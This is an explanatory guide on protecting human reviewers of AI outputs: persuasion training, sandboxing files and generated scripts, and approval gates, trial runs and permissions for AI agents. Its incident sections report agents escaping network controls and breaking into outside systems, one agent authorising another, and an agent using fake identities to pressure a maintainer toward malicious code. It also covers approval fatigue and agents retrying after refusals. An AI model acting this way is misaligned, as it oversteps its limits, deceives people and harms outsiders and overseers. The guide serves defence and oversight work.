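Walsh also recommends teaching employees to recognise a model's persuasive tactics. A trainer could show reviewers real outputs in which flattery or a large number of figures accompanied a wrong answer, and then explain the mistake. Some alignment researchers would go further and have models look for ways to mislead people, so that developers can use the results to train reviewers and automatic detectors. These results would also be useful to fraudsters, so developers would have to guard them closely.

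There is little evidence that training reviewers to resist persuasion works. The coaching for debaters taught them how to persuade, not how to resist persuasion. If people can hardly sense when claims are false, practice in checking claims may help more than lessons in spotting a manipulative tone, because an accurate answer can be flattering and a false one dry. Training also can't cover every form of influence, since an agent may pressure the reviewer instead of arguing, as one did with a software maintainer.

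An employer should test whether training improves reviewers' judgement or only makes them more suspicious. Before and after training, reviewers can assess outputs that experts have already checked, including persuasive and plain versions of both right and wrong answers. Suppose they approve 90 of 100 right answers and 30 of 100 wrong ones before training, and 80 and 20 afterwards. They now reject ten more wrong answers but also ten more right ones, so they have become stricter without getting better at telling the two apart. If they still approved 90 right answers but only 20 wrong ones, the training would have helped. Reviewers may forget what they learned, so the employer should repeat the test a few months later, using new examples in case they remember the old ones.

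## Opening files, code and links in a sandbox

A reviewer who checks every claim carefully can still open a file that infects their computer. A language model produces web links, spreadsheet formulas and computer programs as text, but other software on the reviewer's computer may act on that text. A browser may fetch a picture as soon as the output appears, and an office program may run a small program inside a document. A script that the reviewer runs to test it can usually read or delete any file the reviewer can.

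The underlying mistake is passing a model's output to other software without first checking it or making it harmless. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, calls this improper output handling. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* points out that whoever writes the prompt can influence the output. A stranger's prompt could therefore affect what runs on a reviewer's computer.

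Improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth in OWASP's 2026 list of ten risks, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a comparison with the previous edition by the security company Citadelo. The ranking combines expert votes with records of incidents in AI applications generally, so it doesn't show how often outputs damage reviewers' computers. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement (2026), Steve Wilson, who founded the list, recommends assuming that AI will sometimes "fail or be fooled". For reviewers, that means treating every output as if it might contain active content.

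The table lists five protections, from the simplest to the most elaborate.

| Protection | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Plain-text display | Scripts that a browser would run | Code that the reviewer copies and runs |
| Links and remote images switched off | Automatic requests that reveal the reviewer's location or leak data | Sources that the reviewer has to visit |
| Documents converted to flat images | Programs inside the document | Deceptive words and pictures |
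| Browser on a separate machine | Web pages that attack the browser | Passwords that the reviewer types into a fake page |
| Disposable virtual machine without network access or credentials | Most damage and theft by a program under test | Flaws in the virtual machine software, and anything the reviewer copies out |

### Plain text, links and images

A review tool can display an output safely by encoding it, which means replacing the characters that a browser treats as instructions. For example, the sign < marks the start of an instruction on a web page. If the tool sends the code `&lt;` instead, the browser shows the sign but doesn't act on it, so the reviewer can read a script without running it.

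Even plain text can be unsafe in some programs. In April 2026 a security team disclosed that iTerm2, a popular terminal (a window for typing commands), could act on certain text it displayed. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *April is the cruelest month* (2026) explains that the foundation's software replaces risky control characters with a harmless symbol before it prints untrusted text. Developers who read model outputs in a terminal need the same protection.

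Reviewers who rate the layout of an answer need to see its headings and tables, which the tool can display while still blocking scripts and remote images. The browser fetches a remote image from another computer, and the request reveals the reviewer's internet address and approximate location. Reporters Without Borders' *Securely opening suspicious documents with Dangerzone* warns journalists about PDFs that do this. A remote image's web address can also contain text from the conversation, so displaying the output could send a user's private details to a stranger.

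OWASP recommends a strict content security policy, which lists the places from which a page may load scripts, images and other material. The browser blocks everything else, which helps if the encoding fails. The tool should also show each link as a full address that the reviewer can't click, because a link's text may name one website while the link leads to another.

### Turning documents into pictures

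Journalists also have to open files from strangers, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation maintains a free program for them called Dangerzone. Freedom of the Press Foundation describes how it works:

1. Dangerzone opens the document inside a sandbox without network access, and converts it to a PDF if necessary.
2. Still inside the sandbox, it turns each page into pixels, recorded as amounts of red, green and blue.
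3. It passes only the pixels out of the sandbox.
4. It assembles the pixels into a new PDF, and text recognition can make the words searchable again.

This process removes macros, which are small programs inside office documents, because a list of colours contains nothing to run. Dangerzone doesn't have to recognise a macro to remove it, so the method also works against malicious code that antivirus software would miss.

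The alternative to conversion is sanitisation, where software removes the active parts of a file and leaves the rest unchanged. GCSB's *Content Filtering* (2025), from the New Zealand government's security manual, rates sanitisation as less secure. It also recommends unpacking compressed archives and checking each file inside. The software should limit the memory and disk space this uses, because some archives expand enough to overwhelm a computer. It should also block any file it can't inspect. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Data transfer and upload protection* adds that software should identify a file's type from its contents, since an attacker can easily fake the extension.

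Flattening a document removes some things that reviewers may need. They can't test a formula in a picture of a spreadsheet, so they have to open the original in a virtual machine to do that. Dangerzone can also remove hidden information about a file's origin, so the employer should keep an isolated copy of any original that may need investigation. Dangerzone doesn't convert audio, video or compressed archives, according to Reporters Without Borders.

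Employers that keep review computers offline need the separate version of Dangerzone that includes its sandbox. The standard Linux version now downloads the sandbox on first use, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Dangerzone 0.11.0 released* (2026).

A flattened page can still deceive a reviewer. VirusTotal (2025), a service that scans files for malware, describes a PDF made to look like a download page for pirated films to get people to click. Flattening would disable its links, but the page would look the same, and a reviewer might type a visible address into a browser.

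### Visiting links from another machine

Reviewers who check an answer's sources have to visit websites that the model chose, and just visiting a website can be dangerous. The US government's cybersecurity agency warns that malicious advertisements can compromise a network even if nobody clicks on them (CISA, 2023).

The agency's recommendations include browser isolation. Local isolation runs the browser in a sandbox or virtual machine on the reviewer's own computer. Remote isolation runs it on a separate machine, which removes malicious code and forwards the cleaned page. A page that attacks the browser damages the separate machine, and the website receives that machine's internet address instead of the reviewer's.

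CISA considers isolation the most complex of its four measures against malicious advertisements and potentially the most expensive to set up, though it may save money later. Isolation can't stop a reviewer from entering a password on a fake login page. The isolated browser should therefore hold no saved passwords, and reviewers shouldn't use it to log in to anything.

### What containers and virtual machines share with the host

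Containers and virtual machines can both serve as sandboxes. They differ mainly in how they use the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls access to files, memory and the network. A container has its own files and programs but uses the kernel of its host, the computer it runs on. A virtual machine has a complete operating system with its own kernel and runs on hardware simulated by software called a hypervisor.

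| | Container | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Shared with the host | Its own |
| Typical size | Megabytes | Gigabytes |
| Typical starting time | Milliseconds | Seconds |
| Main barrier between a malicious program and the host | The shared kernel | The hypervisor |

CyberDefenders' *Containerization* notes that a program that escapes a container reaches the host and every other container on it. A program in a virtual machine would have to get past the hypervisor first.

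In *Safe Ride into the Dangerzone*, Métaireau, Pyrgiotis and Perot (2024) call virtual machines the "gold standard" of isolation. Dangerzone's developers had tried them but found them hard to maintain across operating systems, so they went back to containers. In 2024 they added gVisor, a program from Google that sits between a container and the kernel. It intercepts every system call, which is a program's request to the kernel, such as to open a file. It handles most of these itself and makes only a restricted set of its own calls to the real kernel.

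The extra layer proved useful in April 2026, when another security team disclosed a flaw that let any ordinary user take full control of Linux systems going back to 2017. Dangerzone's developers tried the published attack inside their sandbox, and it failed because gVisor doesn't support the feature that the attack exploits. They tested only one attack, on their own product, so this doesn't show that gVisor would stop other attacks, and employers still need to install updates promptly.

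A virtual machine is the safer choice for code that nobody has read. But if the virtual machine has a network connection, a folder shared with the reviewer's laptop or a saved access key, a malicious script could still steal much of what it could steal from the laptop itself.

### Reviewing a generated program

Suppose a user asks a model for a script that merges two customer lists and removes duplicates. A reviewer has to decide whether the script works and is safe to use.

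The reviewer first reads the script as plain text. It looks sensible but relies on an unfamiliar package, a bundle of code that someone else has published. OWASP warns that models sometimes invent package names and that developers may then download malware. This can happen when an attacker publishes a package under an invented name. The reviewer confirms that this package exists and looks up its publisher, but the package contains too much code to read.

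The reviewer then starts a virtual machine from the employer's clean copy. The employer's software copies the package onto the machine and disconnects the network before installing the package, because installation can run code. The machine holds two lists of invented customers, one with 120 names and one with 100. Twenty people appear on both lists, so a correct result has 200 names. The machine also holds a decoy file of fake passwords, but no real data or credentials.

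The script produces a list of 200 customers. A reviewer who looked only at the list would approve it, but the record of what the script accessed shows two problems.

| What the script did | Did the task require it? |
|---|---|
| Read the two customer lists | Yes |
| Wrote a merged list | Yes |
| Read the decoy password file | No |
| Tried twice to contact an outside computer | No |

With the network off, both attempts to make contact failed. The recording software has to run where the script can't access it, or a malicious script could alter the evidence. One option is to run the script under gVisor inside the virtual machine and record the system calls that gVisor intercepts.

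The reviewer rejects the script by typing a verdict and the reason into a form on their own computer. They don't copy the merged list, the script or the package out of the virtual machine, since any could carry something harmful. The employer's software then destroys the virtual machine, along with anything the script changed or left behind. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) describes a similar routine for containers, which operators destroy and replace instead of changing.

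Testing a script in a sandbox takes longer than running it on a laptop. If starting the sandbox and reading its record add three minutes to each review, a reviewer who tests 40 scripts a day needs two extra hours, and the quota has to allow for them.

### What a sandbox can't do

A sandbox protects the computer but not the person looking at the screen. Dangerzone, for example, turns a document's pages into images, which its creator, Micah Lee, compares to printing the document and scanning it back in. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Making electronic documents safer to work with* notes that the content on the screen stays the same. But because the pages are now images, the employer can blur them or show them in steps.

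A program that behaves well in a sandbox may behave differently outside it. Even if the record in the example had shown nothing unusual, the script might have been written to act only on a certain date or on real customer records. It also couldn't have downloaded a harmful second part, because the sandbox had no network connection. Some malicious programs check whether they are running in a virtual machine and do nothing if they are. A sandbox test can also miss accidental bugs. For example, the script might fail on names with accents, but the dummy lists might not contain any.

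Repeating the test helps only a little. If a program misbehaves at random in 1% of runs, ten test runs have about a 90% chance of showing nothing wrong. It would take about 300 clean runs to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Even then, the tests would miss a program that misbehaves only under conditions the reviewer never creates. Reviewers can change the clock and the dummy data between runs, but they can't test every condition.

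This uncertainty matters more if someone will use the script after the review. If the reviewer is only rating it to help train a model, nobody needs to run it again. If a company will use it on real customer lists, the reviewer should approve access only to those lists, and the company's computers should block the script from opening other files or connecting to the internet.

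## When the output acts in the world

The methods described so far assume that an output does nothing until someone reads, opens or runs it. A suspicious script can sit in a queue for a week without harming anyone, so the employer can decide who sees it, when, and with what protection.

An AI agent's actions often take effect before anyone reviews them. If an agent has deleted a shop's customer records by the time a reviewer reads the log, the damage falls on customers, who never agreed to take part in the review. If the shop has no backup, nobody can restore the records. Blurring or summarising the log might spare the reviewer some distress but would not help the customers.

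### Judging an outcome before it happens

Alignment researchers described this problem years before such agents were in common use. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed training agents with a model of what people want, learned from their feedback. They pointed out that most research on such training used simulations, which researchers can restart after any disaster. In the real world, some outcomes are so harmful that an agent has to avoid them altogether. Their examples include an email that an assistant should never write and a cooking robot that uses poisonous ingredients. Feedback after the fact comes too late to prevent these outcomes, so people have to judge them before they occur.

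Leike and colleagues suggested several ways to do this. A system could generate hypothetical outcomes for people to judge, though these might leave out important details or make no sense. An agent could write a readable plan for a person to approve before a separate component carries it out. The system could also block certain actions, which can work better than penalising them during training because an agent may accept a penalty if it expects a larger reward later. But people then have to know which actions could lead to disaster, and may need help from other AI systems to work that out.

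### Three incidents in 2026

In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that agents they were testing had acted against real people or companies. All three were running cybersecurity tests with fewer safeguards than public products have, so the incidents don't show how often ordinary agents do this.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. In July they broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. Many of the agents were stuck on test problems that no OpenAI model had solved and were looking for answers elsewhere.

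In late May, one OpenAI team had noticed unauthorised messages between agents and some internet access. But the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant the messages were. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI's own alert came three days later. OpenAI already had software that monitors agents' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

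The sandbox failed because it was connected to a shared internal service with flaws that nobody knew about. A reviewer opening a file can use a virtual machine with no network connection, but many agents need some connection to do their work, and each connection is a possible way out of the sandbox. The incident also shows that approvals need to come through a channel that only authorised people can use. One agent doubted whether it should run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation.

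After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, with the earliest case in April. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that supplied the tests. For most of each run, the models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.

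When the models encountered signs that their targets were real, the oldest carried on, the second concluded that it was still in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Anthropic cautions against drawing conclusions about newer models from three isolated incidents.

The set-up mistake was simple, and testing the connection before the first run could have revealed it. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations. Neither had noticed the intrusion, so they had no chance to act as reviewers.

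The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar problem when it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in 10 of these runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

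No agent broke out of the sandbox, which protected AISI's other systems. But AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so the sandbox didn't protect people outside. The maintainer did a reviewer's job by examining an AI output and rejecting it, but without the warnings, spare time or support that an employer could provide. AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome. Developers can't set an exposure limit for strangers, so they have to control what the agent does to those people.

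### Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

People can't check every action, so the system has to pick out those where a mistake would be permanent. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's memory of a task, which the operator can always restore to an earlier state, from changes to the outside world, which may be irreversible. It classifies actions by their effect on the outside world. Some change nothing, while others have no remedy or only one that costs too much.

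The damage an action could do also matters. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that considers both reversibility and impact. The gate first blocks actions that are always forbidden, then allows those known to be low-risk, and sends everything else to a person. A shop might set up its customer-service agent like this:

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | What the gate does |
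|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | There is nothing to undo | Allows it |
| Correct a delivery address and keep the old one | Yes, until the parcel leaves | Allows it and keeps a record |
| Refund £15 | Only if the customer agrees to pay again | Allows it, because the amount is small |
| Email a customer about a legal complaint | No | Asks a person |
| Delete accounts that have no backup | No | Asks a person |
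| Publish the customer list | No | Blocks it |

The same command can belong in different rows depending on the circumstances. Deleting an account is reversible if the shop has a tested backup. The shop can correct a wrong price on its website, but some customers may already have paid it. Even looking something up carries a risk, because an agent that has read private details might later repeat them to someone else.

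Harmless steps can also combine to cause harm. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this problem. Suppose the shop's agent is allowed to export customer lists to an internal folder, and also to make folders public so that it can share brochures. If it does both with the same folder, it publishes the customer list. The gate therefore has to check each action against what the agent has already done.

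### The number of approvals

Suppose a company runs 20 agents that each take 30 actions an hour, and a person needs two minutes to review an action. Reviewing all 600 actions would take 20 reviewer-hours every hour, so the company would need a full-time reviewer for every agent. If only 5% of the actions can't be undone and the company holds only those for review, reviewers have to check 30 actions an hour, which takes one reviewer-hour.

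One reviewer still isn't enough, because requests arrive unevenly. Someone who needs the full hour to review an average hour's requests will fall behind whenever several come at once, and will never have time to catch up or take a break. With two reviewers, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 40 seconds, assuming requests arrive at random and reviews vary in length.

The saving also depends on sorting the actions correctly. In an eight-hour day, the agents take 240 irreversible actions. If the system mistakes 2% of them for reversible ones, about five take effect each day without review. As with outputs that pass triage, someone should read a random sample of the actions the system allowed. This won't reverse them, but it can show which rules to change.

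### Approval fatigue

People who receive many requests tend to approve them without much thought. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask users for approval before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. This rate alone doesn't prove that they are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe.

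Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew that researchers were evaluating them but not what the researchers were measuring.

| Who checked the command | Share of dangerous commands caught |
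|---|---|
| All testers | 13.6% (143 of 1,053) |
| Testers early in a session | About 17% |
| Testers who had already seen 50 or more requests | About 5% |
| Anthropic's automatic classifier | 89% (937 of 1,053) |

The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. Using both would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, hardly more than the classifier alone.

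Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most requests with the classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual. Some of the decline over a session could also arise because people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 requests. But these weaknesses probably don't explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests lead to unsafe approvals, but notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that the classifier resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

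Anthropic's data from real use show the same pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval included a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This evidence is less reliable because users chose which mode to use, perhaps for different kinds of work, and a model graded the harm.

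Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request didn't tell them enough to decide. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that a long run of approvals may only reflect fatigue or pressure to finish, so software shouldn't treat it as a sign that the user trusts the agent.

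Even the reduced queue in the example could cause fatigue. At 30 requests an hour, a reviewer working alone would receive the fiftieth after an hour and 40 minutes. Someone who only reviews actions might stay more alert than a tester who is busy with code, but an employer should check this. The employer can insert dummy requests that never run, as in Anthropic's experiment, and rotate reviewers before they start to miss these requests.

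Reviewers may also pay more attention when they make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may reject many plans for reasons other than safety, but they are evidently reading the plans. But an approved plan can't cover everything the agent will later find, so the system should still hold irreversible actions for separate approval.

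### What the approver has to see

Reviewers of disturbing text can often work from a softened summary, but a softened summary can be dangerous when they are approving actions. Suppose the shop's agent asks for permission to "tidy up inactive customer accounts". This would permanently delete 4,312 accounts, including 287 with unpaid orders, and there is no backup. The agent's description is accurate, but it leaves out every detail that would make a person refuse. A reviewer who later notices that a summary of text omitted something can usually go back to the original, but someone who approved the deletion may not be able to recover the accounts.

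Showing the raw command doesn't solve this problem. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval requests in real products show a command on a single line, a format that gives less information than any other. A command that looks like a routine installation may run a long script that the approver never sees. The approver needs to know the command's effects: which records it changes, how much money it spends, what messages it sends and to whom, and whether anyone can undo these actions.

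The software that will carry out the action should supply these details, because an agent's own account may be incomplete or persuasive. The request also should not recommend an answer. The experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) uses requests that describe the action without advising the user to approve it.

Employers can test the layout of an approval request before relying on it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes a useful design, in which 80 volunteers each used one of four screens to approve or refuse agents' actions. Two of the screens showed the same facts, one in order of time and the other organised around their combined consequences, so any difference between those two groups would come from the arrangement. The volunteers judged legitimate requests as well as unsafe ones. With only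 unsafe requests, a screen that made people refuse everything would look very safe.

Reviewers can sometimes check exactly what an action will do without being exposed to distressing material. Suppose an AI agent that handles abuse complaints asks to send a graphic photograph to the police. The screen can blur the photograph but show the recipient's full address, the exact wording of the message and the file name. If the reviewer would need to see the picture to decide, the decision should go to someone who has agreed to see such material.

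It also has to be clear exactly what a refusal covers. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then tried another approach. The person couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit they had tried to set. If a reviewer refuses to let an agent delete accounts, the system should block other ways of deleting them as well as the command the reviewer refused.

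### Trying the action in a copy

Software can find the exact effects of an action by running it first in a copy of the environment. For the shop, it would copy the customer database, run the deletion on the copy and show the approver what disappeared. Having a model predict the effects instead takes fewer resources.

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) mainly tested the cheaper method. They gave agents office-style digital tasks and simulated household tasks under three conditions. In the first, the agent had no predictions. In the second, it could ask a model to predict an action's risks but was free to ignore the answer. In the third, the system automatically checked actions and blocked any predicted to carry serious risk, so the agent had to revise them. The table shows results for the digital tasks, with all scores out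 of 100. The safety score measures how well the agent kept to limits on its tools, files and use of information.

| Agent's model | Safety without predictions | Safety with optional predictions | Safety with enforced predictions | Task completion without predictions | Task completion with enforced predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
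| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Enforced predictions improved safety for all four models on these tasks, but two of them completed noticeably less work. Optional predictions made little difference and lowered the score for two models. Results were worse on household tasks, where enforced predictions raised the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety from 20% to 33% for Gemini but lowered it for the other three. Enforcement also increased the amount of text the models processed by about 6.3 times on digital tasks and 3.2 times on household ones.

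The results were mixed partly because the predictions weren't reliable. Models could be right about most actions while missing many of the risky ones. Several were much worse at spotting risks more than one step ahead.

The agents also didn't use the predictions as intended. When Zhao and colleagues replaced Qwen's predictions with irrelevant text, its safety score rose by another 3.5 points, but task completion fell by 10.5. When they inverted the predictions, safety reached 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7. An agent that completes very few tasks also breaks few rules, so a safety score means little without the completion rate.

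Zhao and colleagues also ran Qwen's proposed actions in a sandbox, so that the feedback came from real effects. Safety was 84.7 and task completion 78.3, no better than with ordinary predictions. The sandbox checked each action separately, and the agent still broke rules later in the task. As with the shop's public folder, checking one step doesn't show what a series of steps will do.

This is a poor result for automatic guardrails, but it doesn't settle whether trial runs help human approvers, because the results went to the agent and not to a person. A person who learns that an action will delete 287 accounts with unpaid orders may use the information better than the agents did. But people might also rely too much on a trial run that shows no problems. In one case, an agent went ahead without further checks after a prediction of zero risk, and a tired approver could easily do the same.

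A trial run has limits too. A copy can show the text of an email but not how the recipient will react. The real database may also change while the request waits. If the trial runs at 10:00 and the approver agrees at 10:30, the command might delete accounts that weren't on the list. The approval should therefore cover only the accounts that the approver saw, and the system should repeat the trial if anything relevant has changed. The copy also needs to be disconnected from the outside world, as it does when testing a generated script.

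### Delays and undo

A delay makes some irreversible actions reversible for a while. If the shop holds every outgoing email for ten minutes, it can cancel a message during that time. At 30 messages an hour, about five would be waiting at any moment.

The delay is useful only if someone or something looks for problems before it ends. A ten-minute delay alone wouldn't have stopped the AISI agents, because their unsanctioned actions began on 25 July and the institute's security team didn't notice unusual activity until 28 July. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions during a test. When OpenAI receives one of its most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

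The company also has to decide what happens if nobody responds. For a routine email, it may be reasonable to send the message when the delay ends. An action that could do serious and permanent harm should wait until a person approves it, even if that takes all night.

Undo systems plan how to reverse an agent's actions before the agent takes them. *POLAR* (2026) describes an earlier system, SagaLLM, that plans a compensating action for each step and runs these in reverse order if the task fails. POLAR itself shows the recovery steps before approval, so the approver can check whether they would work. In the shop's case, the recovery plan "restore accounts from backup" would prompt the approver to ask whether there is a backup.

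Compensating for a mistake doesn't always reverse it. A shop can refund a customer it charged twice, but the customer may already have paid an overdraft fee. It can apologise for sending private details to the wrong person, but that person has still read them. An approver who sees an "undo" button needs to know which effects it would reverse.

### Narrow permissions

Approval, trial runs and undo are ways to catch bad actions the agent is able to take, while narrow permissions remove its ability to take them. The shop could let its agent read only the record of the customer it is answering, refund at most £50 per order and £500 a day, and delete nothing. If the limits work, the shop can't lose more than £500 a day in refunds, however many bad requests a tired reviewer approves.

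Limiting agents' permissions also reduces the number of approvals. If a third of the 30 requests an hour in the earlier example were deletions, the company could stop the agents from deleting records and have staff remove old ones once a month. Reviewers would then receive 20 requests an hour, but the agents could do less and some customers would wait longer.

Willison draws a similar conclusion from Anthropic's results and would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm if something triggered them in the wrong way. But permissions can easily fail to work as intended, as Anthropic's incident shows. Before an agent starts, someone should try an action it is forbidden to take, such as reaching an outside website from its machine, and confirm that it fails.

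Contact with outsiders should have its own rule, because outsiders can't consent to reviewing an agent's work. An employer could stop agents from creating accounts or writing to strangers without approval. Approved messages should state that an AI system wrote them and name a person who can answer questions, so that a recipient such as a software maintainer knows what they are reviewing and whom to ask.
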